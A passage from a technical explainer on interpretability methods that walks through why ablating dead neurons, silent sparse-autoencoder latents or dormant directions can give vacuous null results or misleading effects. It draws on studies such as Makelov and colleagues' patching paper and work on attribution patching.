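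Resampling, another remedy, periodically gives dead latents new weights that point toward inputs the autoencoder reconstructs badly, much as ReDo resets dormant neurons in a reinforcement learning agent. The latent at a given index may therefore detect different features halfway through training and at the end. Both methods change which latents are dead, so a list of dead latents applies only to the checkpoint used to make it.

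### How long a latent must stay silent to count as dead

Gao and colleagues call a latent dead if it has not activated in 10 million tokens, a definition they took from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), Anthropic's study of Claude 3 Sonnet. Simon and colleagues use 100,000 held-out examples and report that the share of dead latents levels off by about that number. Under the 3/n rule from the section on OPT, the upper bound on how often a latent fires is a hundred times looser with 100,000 examples than with 10 million tokens.

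Other papers use different windows. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) counts a latent as dead if it missed the top k for 5 million of the model's internal vectors. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), on medical search, requires that the latent never activate on the training corpus or training queries. In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), the auxiliary loss treats a latent as dead after only 100 training steps without activating on GPT-2, or 1,000 on Mistral.

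A window given in steps is hard to interpret without the batch size. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use 250 steps in *Cross-Layer TopK*, or about 8.2 million tokens. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* uses 10,000 steps, or about 41 million tokens for Llama 3.1 8B. The second window is forty times as long in steps but only about five times as long in tokens.

A short window makes sense for deciding which latents need help during training, because a mistake does little harm, but it is poor evidence that a latent never fires. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained autoencoders on artificial data and found that many latents appeared dead when only a few could be active at once. These latents still fired occasionally, though much less often than once per window.

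Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put every feature in their data themselves, and even the rarest was meant to appear about once in 2,000 samples. A latent that fires less than once in hundreds of thousands of samples therefore can't be a good detector of any of them. The researchers suggest that training had settled on a poor solution. In language models, such latents may still detect rare patterns, but this result shows that occasional firing is weak evidence that they do.

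### How many latents are dead

According to Gao and colleagues, only 12 million of the 34 million latents in Anthropic's largest Claude 3 Sonnet autoencoder were alive, so about 65% were dead. In OpenAI's 16-million-latent autoencoder for GPT-4, only 7% were dead. Gao and colleagues attribute the lower rate to the auxiliary loss and to initializing the encoder as a copy of the decoder. Without such measures, up to 90% of latents died in their tests.

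Recent figures vary just as widely:

| Autoencoder | Latents | Share dead |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, TopK, no auxiliary loss | 131,072 | 80–88% |
| Qwen3-8B, TopK across layers, auxiliary loss | 32,768 per layer | 3.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, JumpReLU, a different auxiliary loss | 32,768 per layer | 41.2% |
| Gemini text embeddings, TopK, no auxiliary loss | 9,216 | 29.4% |
| Gemini text embeddings, TopK, auxiliary loss | 9,216 | 0.4% |

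The Llama figures come from *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, and the Gemini figures, with 64 active latents per input, come from *Explanations that Transfer*. The Qwen rows are from Zhuo and colleagues at ByteDance, who have released the weights of their model, a cross-layer transcoder. This is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it takes the input of each feed-forward block and reconstructs the outputs of that block and all later ones. The share of latents that are dead is hard to find for other collections released in 2025 and 2026.

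The rows differ in model, size, training length and definition, so only comparisons within a study are very informative. In the Gemini study, the auxiliary loss cut the average number of dead latents from 2,713 to 38, with an uncertainty of ±116 on the second figure across three runs. Allowing more latents to be active also reduced the share of dead latents in that study, to 4.1% at 256 active latents. But the share can also rise with the number of active latents. On Pythia 70M, *Feature Starvation* reports 2.3% dead at 16 active latents and 13.9% at 32.

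The gap between JumpReLU and TopK in Qwen3-8B may be partly due to tuning. Zhuo and colleagues report that many JumpReLU latents die if the penalty makes activations sparse too quickly, and that avoiding this takes repeated training runs.

Researchers also disagree on the cause. Simon and colleagues trained autoencoders with no dead latents for every language model in their main comparison, so the 80–88% share of dead latents in Llama looks avoidable. The *Feature Starvation* paper attributes dead latents to decoder directions that are too similar, and its design reduced the share to 39–55% but made the reconstructions worse. The paper suggests that training may have been too short to activate the most specialized latents. Judging by its training recipe, it did not use mean-centering, so it is unclear how many of those latents died because of a large average activation.

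A person browsing a published collection of latents may never see the dead ones. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) presents an open-source pipeline that uses language models to write and score a description of each latent. A developer at EleutherAI, where most of the team worked, later reported that, to the best of their knowledge, the pipeline silently left out all dead latents, and that a change to log this more clearly was on its way. If so, the average description score covers only live latents, and an autoencoder with 80% of its latents dead could score as well as one with 5% dead. Readers also can't tell from a missing description whether the latent is dead or nobody has labelled it.

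### Zeroing a silent latent, clamping it, or adding its direction

To edit one latent and leave everything else alone, a researcher can compute its activation a, choose a new value a′, and replace the model's vector x with

x + (a′ − a)·u

This is the same change as for a neuron in the first section. The table compares four edits to a latent whose decoder direction has length 1:

| Edit | Change to x if the latent is silent | Change to x if the latent is at 3 |
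|---|---|---|
| Zero the latent | none | −3u |
| Clamp the latent to 8 | +8u | +5u |
| Steer by adding 8u | +8u | +8u |
| Remove everything x contains along u | −(x·u)u | −(x·u)u |

Zeroing a silent latent gives a vacuous null, whether the latent is dead everywhere or just happens to be off on the evaluation prompts.

Clamping a silent latent is the same edit as steering with its decoder direction, u. If clamping the latent to 8 changes the output, the researcher learns how later layers respond to adding 8u. The change doesn't show what the latent does on these prompts, because it is inactive on them. Clamping any other silent latent with the same decoder direction to 8 would give the same result, regardless of what its encoder detects.

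Comparison with random vectors matters most for latents that have been dead since initialization. If no remedy has changed such a latent's decoder weights, its decoder direction is still random, and clamping the latent to a nonzero value adds a random vector to the residual stream. Any large enough random vector will usually change the output, so a researcher who wants to show that this particular direction is special would have to compare its effect with the effects of other random vectors of the same length.

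Clamping a silent latent can also produce a sensible-looking effect that belongs to another latent. *Feature Starvation* reports that the two most similar decoder directions in its TopK autoencoders for Llama had a cosine similarity of 1.000, so they were practically identical. Suppose the two latents of such a pair share a direction u, and on a prompt about Paris one has an activation of 3 while the other is silent. Zeroing the active latent removes its contribution, and zeroing the silent one does nothing. Clamping the active latent to 8 gives a total of 8u, but clamping the silent one to 8 gives 11u because the active latent still contributes 3u. In both cases the model may start writing about Paris, although the silent latent has never contributed to anything the model wrote.

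The edit in the last row of the table differs from zeroing the latent, though the two are easy to confuse. x can have a component along u even when the latent is silent. Latent C in the first table had a pre-activation of 2, and TopK set it to zero only because two others were larger. If C's encoder weights point roughly along its decoder direction, x has a fairly large component in that direction. Removing that component from x would change the model's vector, even though zeroing C would not.

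With TopK, the effect of an edit can also depend on whether it comes before or after the selection. If the researcher deletes latent A before the selection, C moves into the top two and becomes active at 2, so the edit removes 5 times A's direction and adds 2 times C's. If she zeroes A after the selection, C stays at zero. Zeroing a silent latent has the same effect in either order, because it frees no place in the top k. Clamping one does depend on the order, since setting D's pre-activation to 8 before the selection pushes B out, and any effect could then come from adding D or from losing B.

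### Fifty prompts and a latent that is alive elsewhere

Most latents that a researcher picks from a published collection will be alive and have a description, a firing rate and example texts, but they may still not activate on her prompts.

Suppose a researcher picks a latent that fires on one token in 10,000 and whose example texts are about indemnity clauses in contracts. She wants to know whether the model uses it when answering questions about cooking. Her 50 prompts have 20 tokens each, for a total of 1,000 positions. If the latent fired at random at that rate, the chance of it not firing at any of them would be 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%.

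She runs the unedited model, records the latent at all 1,000 positions and finds only zeros, so zeroing it will leave all 50 answers the same. When she clamps it to 8 at every position, 12 answers change. The recording already showed that the latent contributes nothing to the model's normal answers, and neither experiment changes that. The 12 changed answers show that the model's cooking answers are sensitive to the latent's direction, but if adding 8 times a random direction changes 11 answers, they show very little about this direction in particular.

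She then writes 50 questions about contracts, and the latent fires in 44 of them. Zeroing it now changes the model's internal vectors in those 44 prompts, so an unchanged answer would be informative. If it fired in only 6, zeroing it could not change the other 44 answers, and including them would dilute any average effect. The published firing rate is one in 10,000 in all these cases, so she can't use it to tell them apart.

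A latent that activates on one prompt may not activate on a similarly worded one. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) compares a base prompt with more specific versions that add compatible adjectives to its noun, and looks for latents that are active on the base prompt but inactive on a more specific one. It separates latents whose pre-activation is now near zero from those whose pre-activation is strongly negative, and interprets the second group as suppressed. In a TopK autoencoder, a latent can also become inactive when its own pre-activation hasn't changed, because the number of active latents is fixed and those activated by the adjective displace others.

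Whether a latent counts as dead also depends on the data used for the count. Gao and colleagues trained and tested on texts of 64 tokens, so a latent that looks dead in their data could be active later in a long document. Zhuo and colleagues excluded tokens with unusually large activations, almost all of which were the first token of a text, so a latent that fires only there would count as dead in their study.

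A latent can be active under one activation rule and silent under another, even on the same text. During training, BatchTopK limits the total number of active latents across a batch of tokens. After training, it uses a fixed threshold for each latent instead. Zhuo and colleagues tested a version of this method and found that an average of 360 latents were active per token with the training rule but only 289 with the thresholds. The method estimates each threshold from batches in which the latent fired, when its activation tends to be unusually strong, so the thresholds are too high, especially for rare latents. A firing rate recorded during training may therefore overstate how often a rare latent fires once the thresholds are in use.

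### When the reconstruction itself changes the output

Some researchers run the model on the reconstruction x̂ instead of the original x, and edit latents in that setup. The reconstruction is never perfect, and omitting the part it misses, x − x̂, can change the output even if nobody edits a latent.

Gao and colleagues measured the damage by putting their 16-million-latent autoencoder's reconstructions into GPT-4. The model then predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of the computing power used to train GPT-4. The same autoencoder looks much better on another common measure, which compares using the reconstruction with zeroing the vector. The reconstruction avoided 98.2% of the loss that zeroing caused. Gao and colleagues warn that zeroing the vector does so much harm that even a poor reconstruction scores well on this measure.

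Suppose the researcher with the cooking questions works this way and gets these results (illustrative figures):

| Run | Correct answers out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Original model | 46 |
| Model running on the reconstruction | 41 |
| Model running on the reconstruction, silent latent zeroed | 41 |

If she compares the last run with the first, she will wrongly attribute the loss of five correct answers to removing the latent, when the reconstruction caused all of it. The latent was already at zero, so the second and third runs are identical in every number the model computes. Ablating a silent latent can therefore appear to have an effect when the comparison also includes the reconstruction's error.

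She can avoid the mistake by comparing the third run with the second, or by adding x − x̂ back to the edited reconstruction, which gives the formula in the previous part of this section. Both methods have a drawback when the latent is active. Running the model on reconstructions already impairs it, and it may no longer use the information she wants to test. Adding x − x̂ back avoids this impairment but also restores whatever the autoencoder failed to capture, which may include the same information.

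The reconstruction error, x − x̂, can be large. In the TopK autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B, it contained between a third and a half of the variance in the model's activations. In the Qwen3-8B transcoder with a fixed number of active latents per layer, it contained over 40% of the variance in layers 15 to 19. Dead latents make this worse, since an autoencoder with 32,000 latents, 70% of them dead, has only 9,600 directions for reconstructing activations. If no live latent represents indemnity clauses, the model may still represent them in x − x̂, and zeroing each latent in turn would not reveal this.

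## Edits that make a dormant direction act

An edit to an inactive unit can mislead a researcher by having no effect. An edit can also have a large effect because it switches on something that contributed nothing to the model's normal answer, and she may then wrongly conclude that the model was using the part she edited. This can happen even when she only copies values from another real input.

### Copying one direction from another input

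Activation patching runs a model on one input, the base, but replaces some of its activations with those from another input, the source. Suppose a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". If a researcher copies in one layer's activations from "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the answer changes to "Paris", that layer seems to encode which landmark the sentence names.

Information is often spread over many neurons in a layer, so researchers also patch along a direction. A direction v is a vector of length 1 with one entry per neuron, and the layer's value along v is the dot product of v with its activations h. The patch gives the base run the source's value along v and leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged:

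h_new = h_base + (v·h_source − v·h_base)v

If v has only one non-zero entry, this is an ordinary patch of one neuron. Otherwise the change affects every neuron with a non-zero entry in v, including any that have the same activation on both inputs.

### A network with three units

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can go wrong in a network that takes a number x and outputs the same number. It has three hidden units:

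| Unit | Activation | Outgoing weight | Contribution to the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unread | x | 0 | 0 |
| Silent | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Working | x | 1 | x |

The unread unit's activation varies with the input but has no effect on later computation, while the silent unit has the largest outgoing weight but is dead on every input.

With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, the hidden activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Patching the working unit gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, the same as for the source input. Patching the unread unit gives (5, 0, 1), and patching the silent unit leaves (1, 0, 1), so the output stays at 1 in both cases.

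Now let v point halfway between the unread and silent units, so v = (0.707, 0.707, 0):

1. The value along v is 0.707 for the base and 3.536 for the source, a difference of 2.828.
2. Multiplying this difference by v gives a change of (2, 2, 0).
3. The new activations are (1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1).
4. The output is 0×3 + 2×2 + 1×1 = 5.

This patch produces the same output as patching the working unit, but it leaves the working unit unchanged. The two inputs differ in the unread unit, and the patch turns half of that difference into activity in the silent unit. Copying both units' activations in full would give (5, 0, 1) and leave the output at 1.

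No input to this network produces (3, 2, 1), because the hidden activations always have the form (x, 0, x). Resampling a whole unit inserts only values that the unit takes naturally, but patching along a direction can insert values that it never takes. With the inputs swapped, the same patch sets the silent unit to −2, which a ReLU neuron can never output.

Makelov and colleagues call a direction dormant if swapping its value between inputs from the dataset barely changes the output, but setting it to some other value would change the output. Their definition does not require a small activation, so a unit whose activation is always 3 could qualify.

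### A direction in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, using prompts such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to". The correct answer is the name that appears only once, here "Mary". Earlier research found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 encode whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in layers 9 to 11 use this information to select the other name. The feed-forward block in layer 8 lies between these heads, but the earlier research found no significant contribution from it.

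They used distributed alignment search (DAS) to look for a direction in that block. DAS trains a direction so that patching along it changes the answer in the desired way. They then patched between prompts that differed only in the order of the two names, using names, objects and sentence templates absent from the training data. The table shows how much each patch reduced the gap between the logits of the right and wrong names, where 100% would close the gap.

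| What they patched | Feed-forward block, layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| All activations | −8% | 123.6% |
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The trained direction without its unread part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The unread part alone | 0% | 13.9% |

Patching the whole block slightly increased the model's confidence in the right name, but patching one direction within it cut the logit gap between the right and wrong names by 46.7%. On a prompt with the average gap of about 3.3, that reduction would lower the odds in favour of the right name from about 27 to 1 to about 6 to 1.

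The rows on the "unread part" test whether the direction works like the mixture in the three-unit network. The block has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream with only 768 entries, so at least 2,304 independent combinations of neuron activations cancel out in the output weights and have no effect. Makelov and colleagues split the trained direction into an unread part, made of these combinations, and a remainder. The unread part does nothing by itself, but removing it from the direction reduced the effect from 46.7% to 13.5%. The remainder also differed much less between the two name orders than the unread part did. The match with the three-unit network is only approximate, because a fully dormant remainder would have had no effect.

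The residual stream has no such unread combinations, so for that column they counted a part as unread if three of the heads that choose the name can't use it to decide where to attend. Removing this part made little difference, so they conclude that the model does use the direction in the residual stream.

They also trained a direction on a feed-forward block that had random weights but received the same input as the real one. They measured how the patch changed the random block's output and added that change to the real block's output. The effect was even larger than with the direction from the real block. This is good evidence that a trained direction can have an effect because of where the block is in the network, even if the block has learned nothing about names.

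Similar directions can change a model's factual answers. In GPT-2 XL, patching along a trained direction could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but patching the whole block or only the read part of the direction had almost no effect. Makelov and colleagues show that patching along the full direction is equivalent, at the edited token, to a small change in the block's output weights, of the kind researchers use to overwrite facts. Such an edit can therefore succeed in a layer that never stored the fact. This doesn't matter if the goal is only to change the answer, but it means that a successful edit doesn't show where the model stored the original fact.

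### Whether the effect is an illusion

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), whose group developed DAS, object to calling these effects illusions. They regard the effects as genuine discoveries about how a network represents information.

They argue that the test for an unread part would also reject the working unit in the three-unit network. Raising the working unit by 2 and lowering the silent unit by 1 leaves the output unchanged, and the working unit's direction, (0, 0, 1), lies partly along this combination. Removing that unread part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along it raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, instead of 5.

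However, this result depends on the length of the remainder, which is about 0.45. The patch uses the vector once to measure the difference and again to write it, so a short vector weakens the effect twice. Wu and colleagues note that the original code rescales the remainder to length 1, and say that this makes the unit look even worse. The arithmetic gives the opposite result:

| Direction | Output after the full patch | Read part only | Read part rescaled to length 1 |
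|---|---|---|---|
| Working unit | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| Mixture of unread and silent units | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |

Neither version of the test identifies the working unit. With a single output, only one direction affects the result, so every rescaled remainder is the same. The test can be more informative in GPT-2, where the block's output has 768 entries. If the code rescaled the remainder there too, the remainder's shorter length can't explain the fall to 13.5%.

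Both papers also note that the distinction depends on how we divide the network into units. The three-unit network's hidden activations can be described equally well along three other axes, including the mixture direction. In one such description, the mixture carries the input to the output, another axis varies without affecting the output, and the third is always zero. Patching the original working unit then seems to activate a dormant direction. Makelov and colleagues reply that using such a description in GPT-2 would mean mixing attention heads with feed-forward neurons, which seem to have different functions.

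Wu and colleagues also interpret the weak effect in GPT-2 as a failure to find relevant structure, because patching the direction in the feed-forward block changed the model's answer to the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a single component shouldn't be expected to change the answer, since four heads write the name-order signal and mainly three others read it, and on that view halving the gap is a large effect.

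The criticism of the experiment on facts is stronger. Each direction was trained and tested on the same single pair of facts, so it may only be able to produce one particular answer. This doesn't apply to the experiment on names, which was tested on new prompts.

Makelov and colleagues had already considered in the original paper that the block might contain two parts that both carry the name order and cancel out. They thought this unlikely, partly because the effect also appeared with random weights. The later conference version, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024), keeps the word "illusion" and the same measurements. Its main text doesn't discuss the reply, although Atticus Geiger is an author of both.

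Wu and colleagues are right that the patch shows how later layers respond to an unusual output from the block. But this is weak evidence that the model relies on the block when it answers normally. Patching the whole block tests that more directly, and it suggests that the model gets little information from the block's activations about which name came first.

### Training a direction for a larger effect

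Other trained directions also change the output more than the whole state that contains them. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) asked in *Whose Effect Is It?* how much of this extra effect comes from the network and how much from the way the direction was trained.

If we split a state into orthogonal parts, the effects of patching each part add up to the effect of patching the whole. This holds to first order, so it ignores any curvature in how the output responds. Under this approximation, patching one part can have a larger effect than patching the whole only if the other parts move the output in the opposite direction.

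In the three-unit network, the separate contributions add up exactly to the effect of patching all three units, which raises the output by 4, from 1 to 5. The working unit contributes +4, the mixture of the unread and silent units contributes +4, and the remaining direction, (0.707, −0.707, 0), contributes −4.

Another direction has an even larger effect. Let w be the outgoing weights, (0, 2, 1), and Δ the difference between the source and base activations, (4, 0, 4). The largest change that any single direction can produce is

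(w·Δ + |w||Δ|)/2 = (4 + 12.65)/2 ≈ 8.3

This would raise the output to 9.3, although the source input gives only 5. Training that always rewards a larger effect would move toward this direction, but training that penalises any distance from 5 would not.

Tanyel and Ayvaz compared these two kinds of training across fourteen models. They patched the last state before the output, where copying the whole state has exactly the same effect as switching the input. One version of DAS used cross-entropy, which keeps rewarding a higher probability for the source's answer. The other used squared error to match the effect of switching the input.

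On 100 pairs of film reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B, an edit along the direction trained with cross-entropy moved the log odds of "terrible" over "great" three times as far as switching the whole review did. Across six small models, this ratio ranged from 2.0 to 4.8. When the direction was trained with squared error instead, the edit's effect was close to that of switching the review.

Inside the networks, the cross-entropy version had a larger effect than patching the whole state at most of the places tested, including some where patching the whole state had no significant effect. Here too, changing only the training objective removed most of the excess. The problem also affects published comparisons on CausalGym, a benchmark for methods that find such directions, where the median DAS score is two to three times the score for patching the whole state.

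A larger effect is therefore not stronger evidence that the model uses a direction. Makelov and colleagues also trained their directions to produce large changes in the logits. In GPT-2, the direction scored 46.7% and the whole feed-forward block scored −8%. If effects add up at least roughly, the rest of the block must have lowered the score by about 55 percentage points.

An excess over the whole state's effect doesn't prove that a direction is meaningless. The residual-stream direction that passed Makelov and colleagues' tests also exceeded the whole state's effect, by 17 points. An excess doesn't require a dormant direction either, because two active parts of a state can push the output in opposite ways. Tanyel and Ayvaz's comparison measures how much of the effect exceeds what the whole state produces, but it doesn't identify which neurons the patch switched on.

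### An ablation without effect and a clamp with one

With an input of 1, ablating or clamping one unit of the three-unit network gives:

| Unit | Output after zero ablation | Output after clamping the unit to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Unread | 1 | 1 |
| Silent | 1 | 11 |
| Working | 0 | 5 |

Ablating either the unread unit or the silent unit leaves the output at 1. The unread unit is active but has an outgoing weight of zero, while the silent unit's activation is already zero. Only the silent unit can change the output when clamped to a nonzero value.

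The two results for the silent unit don't conflict, just as they don't for a dead neuron or a dead latent. The ablation shows that the unit contributes nothing now, while the clamp shows how the output would change if the unit were at 5.

Patching along a direction v can activate a dead neuron without the researcher choosing a value for it. Suppose a ReLU neuron is at zero on both prompts, its entry in v is 0.1, and the layer's activations on the two prompts differ by 30 along v. The patch sets the neuron to 3, which adds 3u to the next layer's input, where u is the neuron's vector of outgoing weights. Patching only that neuron between the same prompts would replace zero with zero and give a vacuous null result.

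## What the cases share, and how to check a target before reading a null result

The units in the previous sections are inactive for different reasons, so we need different measurements to detect them, and an ablation that has no effect means something different in each case. In the table, "blocked" means that an edit can't change the output on the inputs where the unit is inactive.

| Unit | Counts as inactive if | Its contribution | Best way to detect it | Blocked edits | Typical mistake |
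|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU neuron, silent on a sample | it is at zero on every recorded input | exactly zero there | largest activation on the evaluation set | ablation with values from that set, changes to outgoing weights, small changes to the bias | assuming it is silent on other text |
| ReLU neuron, provably dead | its pre-activation can't rise above zero on a stated domain | exactly zero on the whole domain | a solver's upper bound | the same, for every input in the domain | using the proof outside the domain |
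| SiLU or GELU neuron | its pre-activation or gate is at zero or below | usually small, rarely zero | largest contribution relative to the residual stream | none for certain | treating "off" as zero |
| Neuron in a reinforcement learning agent | its average activation is small for its layer (the τ-dormancy score) | small on average, sometimes large on rare inputs | largest activation on the evaluation set | as for a silent ReLU neuron, but only if it is at zero on every evaluation input | trusting an average |
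| Attention head | its output is short for its layer | small, almost never zero | output length after the output matrix, at each position | none for certain | judging by the attention map |
| Sparse-autoencoder latent | it is at zero under the activation rule in use | exactly zero | recorded activation under the same rule | zeroing, but not clamping or steering | blaming the latent for the reconstruction's error |
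| Dormant direction | swapping its value between real inputs barely changes the output | little or no effect on the output | comparison with patching the whole component | patching along it alone, approximately | taking a large effect of a mixed direction as evidence of use |

In every row, a unit is inactive only relative to some set of inputs. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows how much the choice of inputs matters. It trained sparse autoencoders on two small Pythia language models and selected 600 latents. It used one part of WikiText-2 to find the next token most associated with each latent, and a different part to test whether ablating the latent made that token harder to predict.

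For 118 of the 600 latents, the token was the "send" in "Townsend". It appeared 140 times in the first part of the data, all in one article, and never in the second part, so the test could not have found an effect on it. In total, 191 latents had too few test cases. The paper leaves them out and reports that ablation supported the proposed association for 45% of the rest. Counting the untestable latents as failures would have lowered this to 31%.

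The rows differ mainly in whether the unit's contribution is exactly zero or only small. If a recording shows that the contribution is exactly zero at every edited position, zeroing the unit can't change the output. If the contribution is only small, a recording can show that a null result is likely, but can't guarantee it.

### A procedure for one ablation

Before interpreting a null result, a researcher can take these steps:

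1. Write down the edit and the output. The edit includes the replacement value, the data it comes from and the positions it applies to. The output should be a number, such as the log-probability of the correct answer.
2. Run the unedited model on the evaluation inputs and record the unit's activation at every position she will edit. If she edits several units together, she should also record each one in the edited run, just before its own edit.
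3. Compute how much the edit changes what the unit writes at each position, |a′ − a|·|u|. Note the share of positions where this is not zero, and its typical and largest size there relative to the residual stream.
4. Compare the outputs with and without the edit, number by number.
5. Run the same code on a unit that other evidence has shown to matter.

The replacement value can affect the result even for live units. Pochinkov and colleagues replaced a random half of the individual components of head outputs in Mistral 7B. Next-token accuracy fell from 60% to 48% with zeros, to 50% with means, and to between 18% and 27% with values from random inputs. The replacement value determined most of the damage, so a report that half the components "were ablated" would be incomplete without it.

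A published list of dead units can't replace the recording in step 2, because it supports only a statistical limit on how often a unit fires, like the 3/n bound for OPT.

### Comparing the outputs

For step 4, the researcher should compare the logits or probabilities rather than the final answers. Combining this comparison with the recorded change from step 3 gives four cases:

| Recorded change in what the unit writes | Outputs equal | Outputs differ |
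|---|---|---|
| Zero at every position | vacuous null | the code edited something else, or the runs differ in another way |
| Not zero at some positions | possibly an informative null | the edit had an effect |

The top right case usually means a mistake, such as the code described earlier that zeroes part of an attention layer's output after the heads have been mixed together. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* compared this edit with the correct one for all 144 heads in GPT-2 Small and found that their effects were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.057. No head was among the five with the largest effects under both edits. The paper's code now first runs tests on a small model to check that the edit zeroes one head's values, that it leaves the other heads' values alone, and that removing it restores the original output exactly.

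Two runs of the same unedited model can differ slightly because computers round numbers and a GPU may add the same numbers in a different order each time. The researcher can measure this noise by running the unedited model twice with the same batch size and settings. If the edited run differs from an unedited run by no more than this noise, she has no sign of an effect. On a CPU there may be no noise. The GPT-2 study ran on a CPU, and repeating its experiments reproduced every result file byte for byte, apart from the timestamps.

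Rounding can also create a difference between the baseline and the edited run. Some autoencoder code subtracts the reconstruction from the model's vector and later adds it back, which may not restore exactly the same numbers. The baseline should therefore go through the same code, with the latent's value unchanged.

In the bottom left case, the edit may not have taken effect, for example because the code changed a copy of the activations. Recording the unit again after the edit would show whether this happened. If the edit did take effect, the null result is informative only if the test could have detected a change, which is the reason for step 5.

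A positive control can fail. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* tried to validate its ablation test by removing, for each latent, the direction that most directly affects the score of the latent's token. To pass, an edit had to hurt predictions of that token more than predictions elsewhere. In Pythia-160M, 79% of these control edits passed in one layer and all of them passed in another. In layer 8 of the larger Pythia-410M, only 7% passed, because removing the direction usually did more harm to other predictions. But 42% of the actual latents in that layer passed, so the problem may lie with the control directions rather than the test. Until this is resolved, the null results in that layer are hard to interpret.

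A control unit whose removal ruins the model shows that the code works, but not that the test can detect a small effect. A better control fires about as often as the target, and removing it has an effect close to the smallest one the researcher would care about.

### Estimating the effect from a gradient

Ablating every unit separately takes one run per unit. A common shortcut, called attribution patching, estimates all the effects with a single backward pass, the computation that produces gradients. For each unit, it multiplies the change in activation by the gradient and adds up the results over positions:

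estimated change = Σ (a′ − a)·(g·u)

Here g is the gradient of the output with respect to the vector the unit writes to, and g·u is the change in the output per unit of activation for very small changes. If zeroing the unit moves its activation from 3 to 0 at one position and g·u is 0.2, the estimated change in the output is −0.6. This is a first-order estimate, meaning it treats the rest of the network as linear.

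The estimate is zero if the edit leaves the activation unchanged, and then it is exactly right. It is also zero if the gradient is zero, but then the true effect may be large. Suppose a live neuron has activation a = 3, and a later neuron adds ReLU(2 − a) directly to the output. The later neuron is off because its pre-activation is −1, so changing a slightly has no effect and the gradient is zero. Zeroing the first neuron raises the later neuron's pre-activation to 2, which adds 2 to the output.

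| Edit | Change in activation | g·u | Estimated change in output | True change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero a dead neuron | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Zero a neuron at 3 that feeds ReLU(2 − a) | −3 | 0 | 0 | +2 |
| Zero a neuron at 3 that feeds ReLU(a − 2) | −3 | 1 | −3 | −1 |

A researcher who saves only the product of the activation change and the gradient can't tell the first row from the second. It is better to save the two factors separately, because only a zero activation change, not a zero gradient, proves that the null result is vacuous.

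The third row shows an overestimate, because the later neuron switches off partway through the edit and the straight line continues past that point. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports a similar tendency to overestimate the effects of patching connections between components. The estimates were about twice the true effects according to the line of best fit, and they explained only 27% of the variation.

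Attention can produce the same kind of false zero as a ReLU. When a head puts nearly all its weight on one token, small changes to the vectors that determine its attention hardly affect the weights, but a large change might redirect the head entirely. *AtP* (2024) found many effects that the estimate missed for this reason. It corrects this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the straight-line approximation only for the rest of the network.

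Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the errors in attribution patching's estimates across 14 combinations of models and tasks. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread of true effects. One attention head in GPT-2 had the seventh-largest true effect but ranked 27th by estimated effect, which was 4.4 times too small. They attribute most of the error to nonlinearities later in the network rather than at the unit itself.

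They also propose a warning score, which divides the approximation's second-order (curvature) term by the first-order estimate. That head scored 1.32, far above their suggested cut-off of 0.3. In tests on Pythia-410M, the cut-off flagged 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of flagged estimates were that bad. The score wouldn't help with ReLU(2 − a), because a ReLU that is off has zero curvature as well as zero gradient. Zhang and Wang's error bounds assume smooth functions such as GELU and SiLU.

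First-order estimates are still useful for screening latents. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compared predictions for ablating single latents with the measured effects. Predictions from the model's own gradient had the right sign far more often than those from a separately trained probe. When a null result matters, though, the researcher should run the actual ablation.

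### Effects that an average hides

Suppose that a latent fires on 0.2% of tokens, and that zeroing it raises the loss by 0.5 nats each time it fires. Averaged over all tokens, the loss rises by

0.002 × 0.5 = 0.001 nats

In a model with a perplexity of 10, this would raise perplexity to 10.01, which looks like no effect. But on the tokens where the latent fires, the probability of the correct next token falls by 39%. The change in perplexity is small because it averages over all tokens, and the edit changes nothing on 99.8% of them.

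How the researcher compares the runs determines whether she can detect the rise. Loss varies across tokens, say with a standard deviation of 3 nats. If she evaluates the two versions of the model on different random samples of 100,000 tokens, the standard error of the difference is about 0.013 nats, 13 times the effect. If she uses the same tokens for both and subtracts the losses token by token, most of the differences are exactly zero, so the standard error drops to about 0.00007 nats and the effect is easy to detect.

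Besides detecting the effect, she should report how many tokens the latent fired on and the average effect on those tokens, because an average rise of 0.001 nats could also come from a latent that fires on every token and hardly matters on any of them. She should identify the tokens from the recorded activations before looking at the losses, to avoid picking out noise.

Zeroing the latent on one token may change the loss on later tokens where it is silent, because of attention. It can't change anything earlier in the text. If the loss changes by more than the numerical noise before the latent first fires, something is wrong with the code.

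### Controls that are as active as the target

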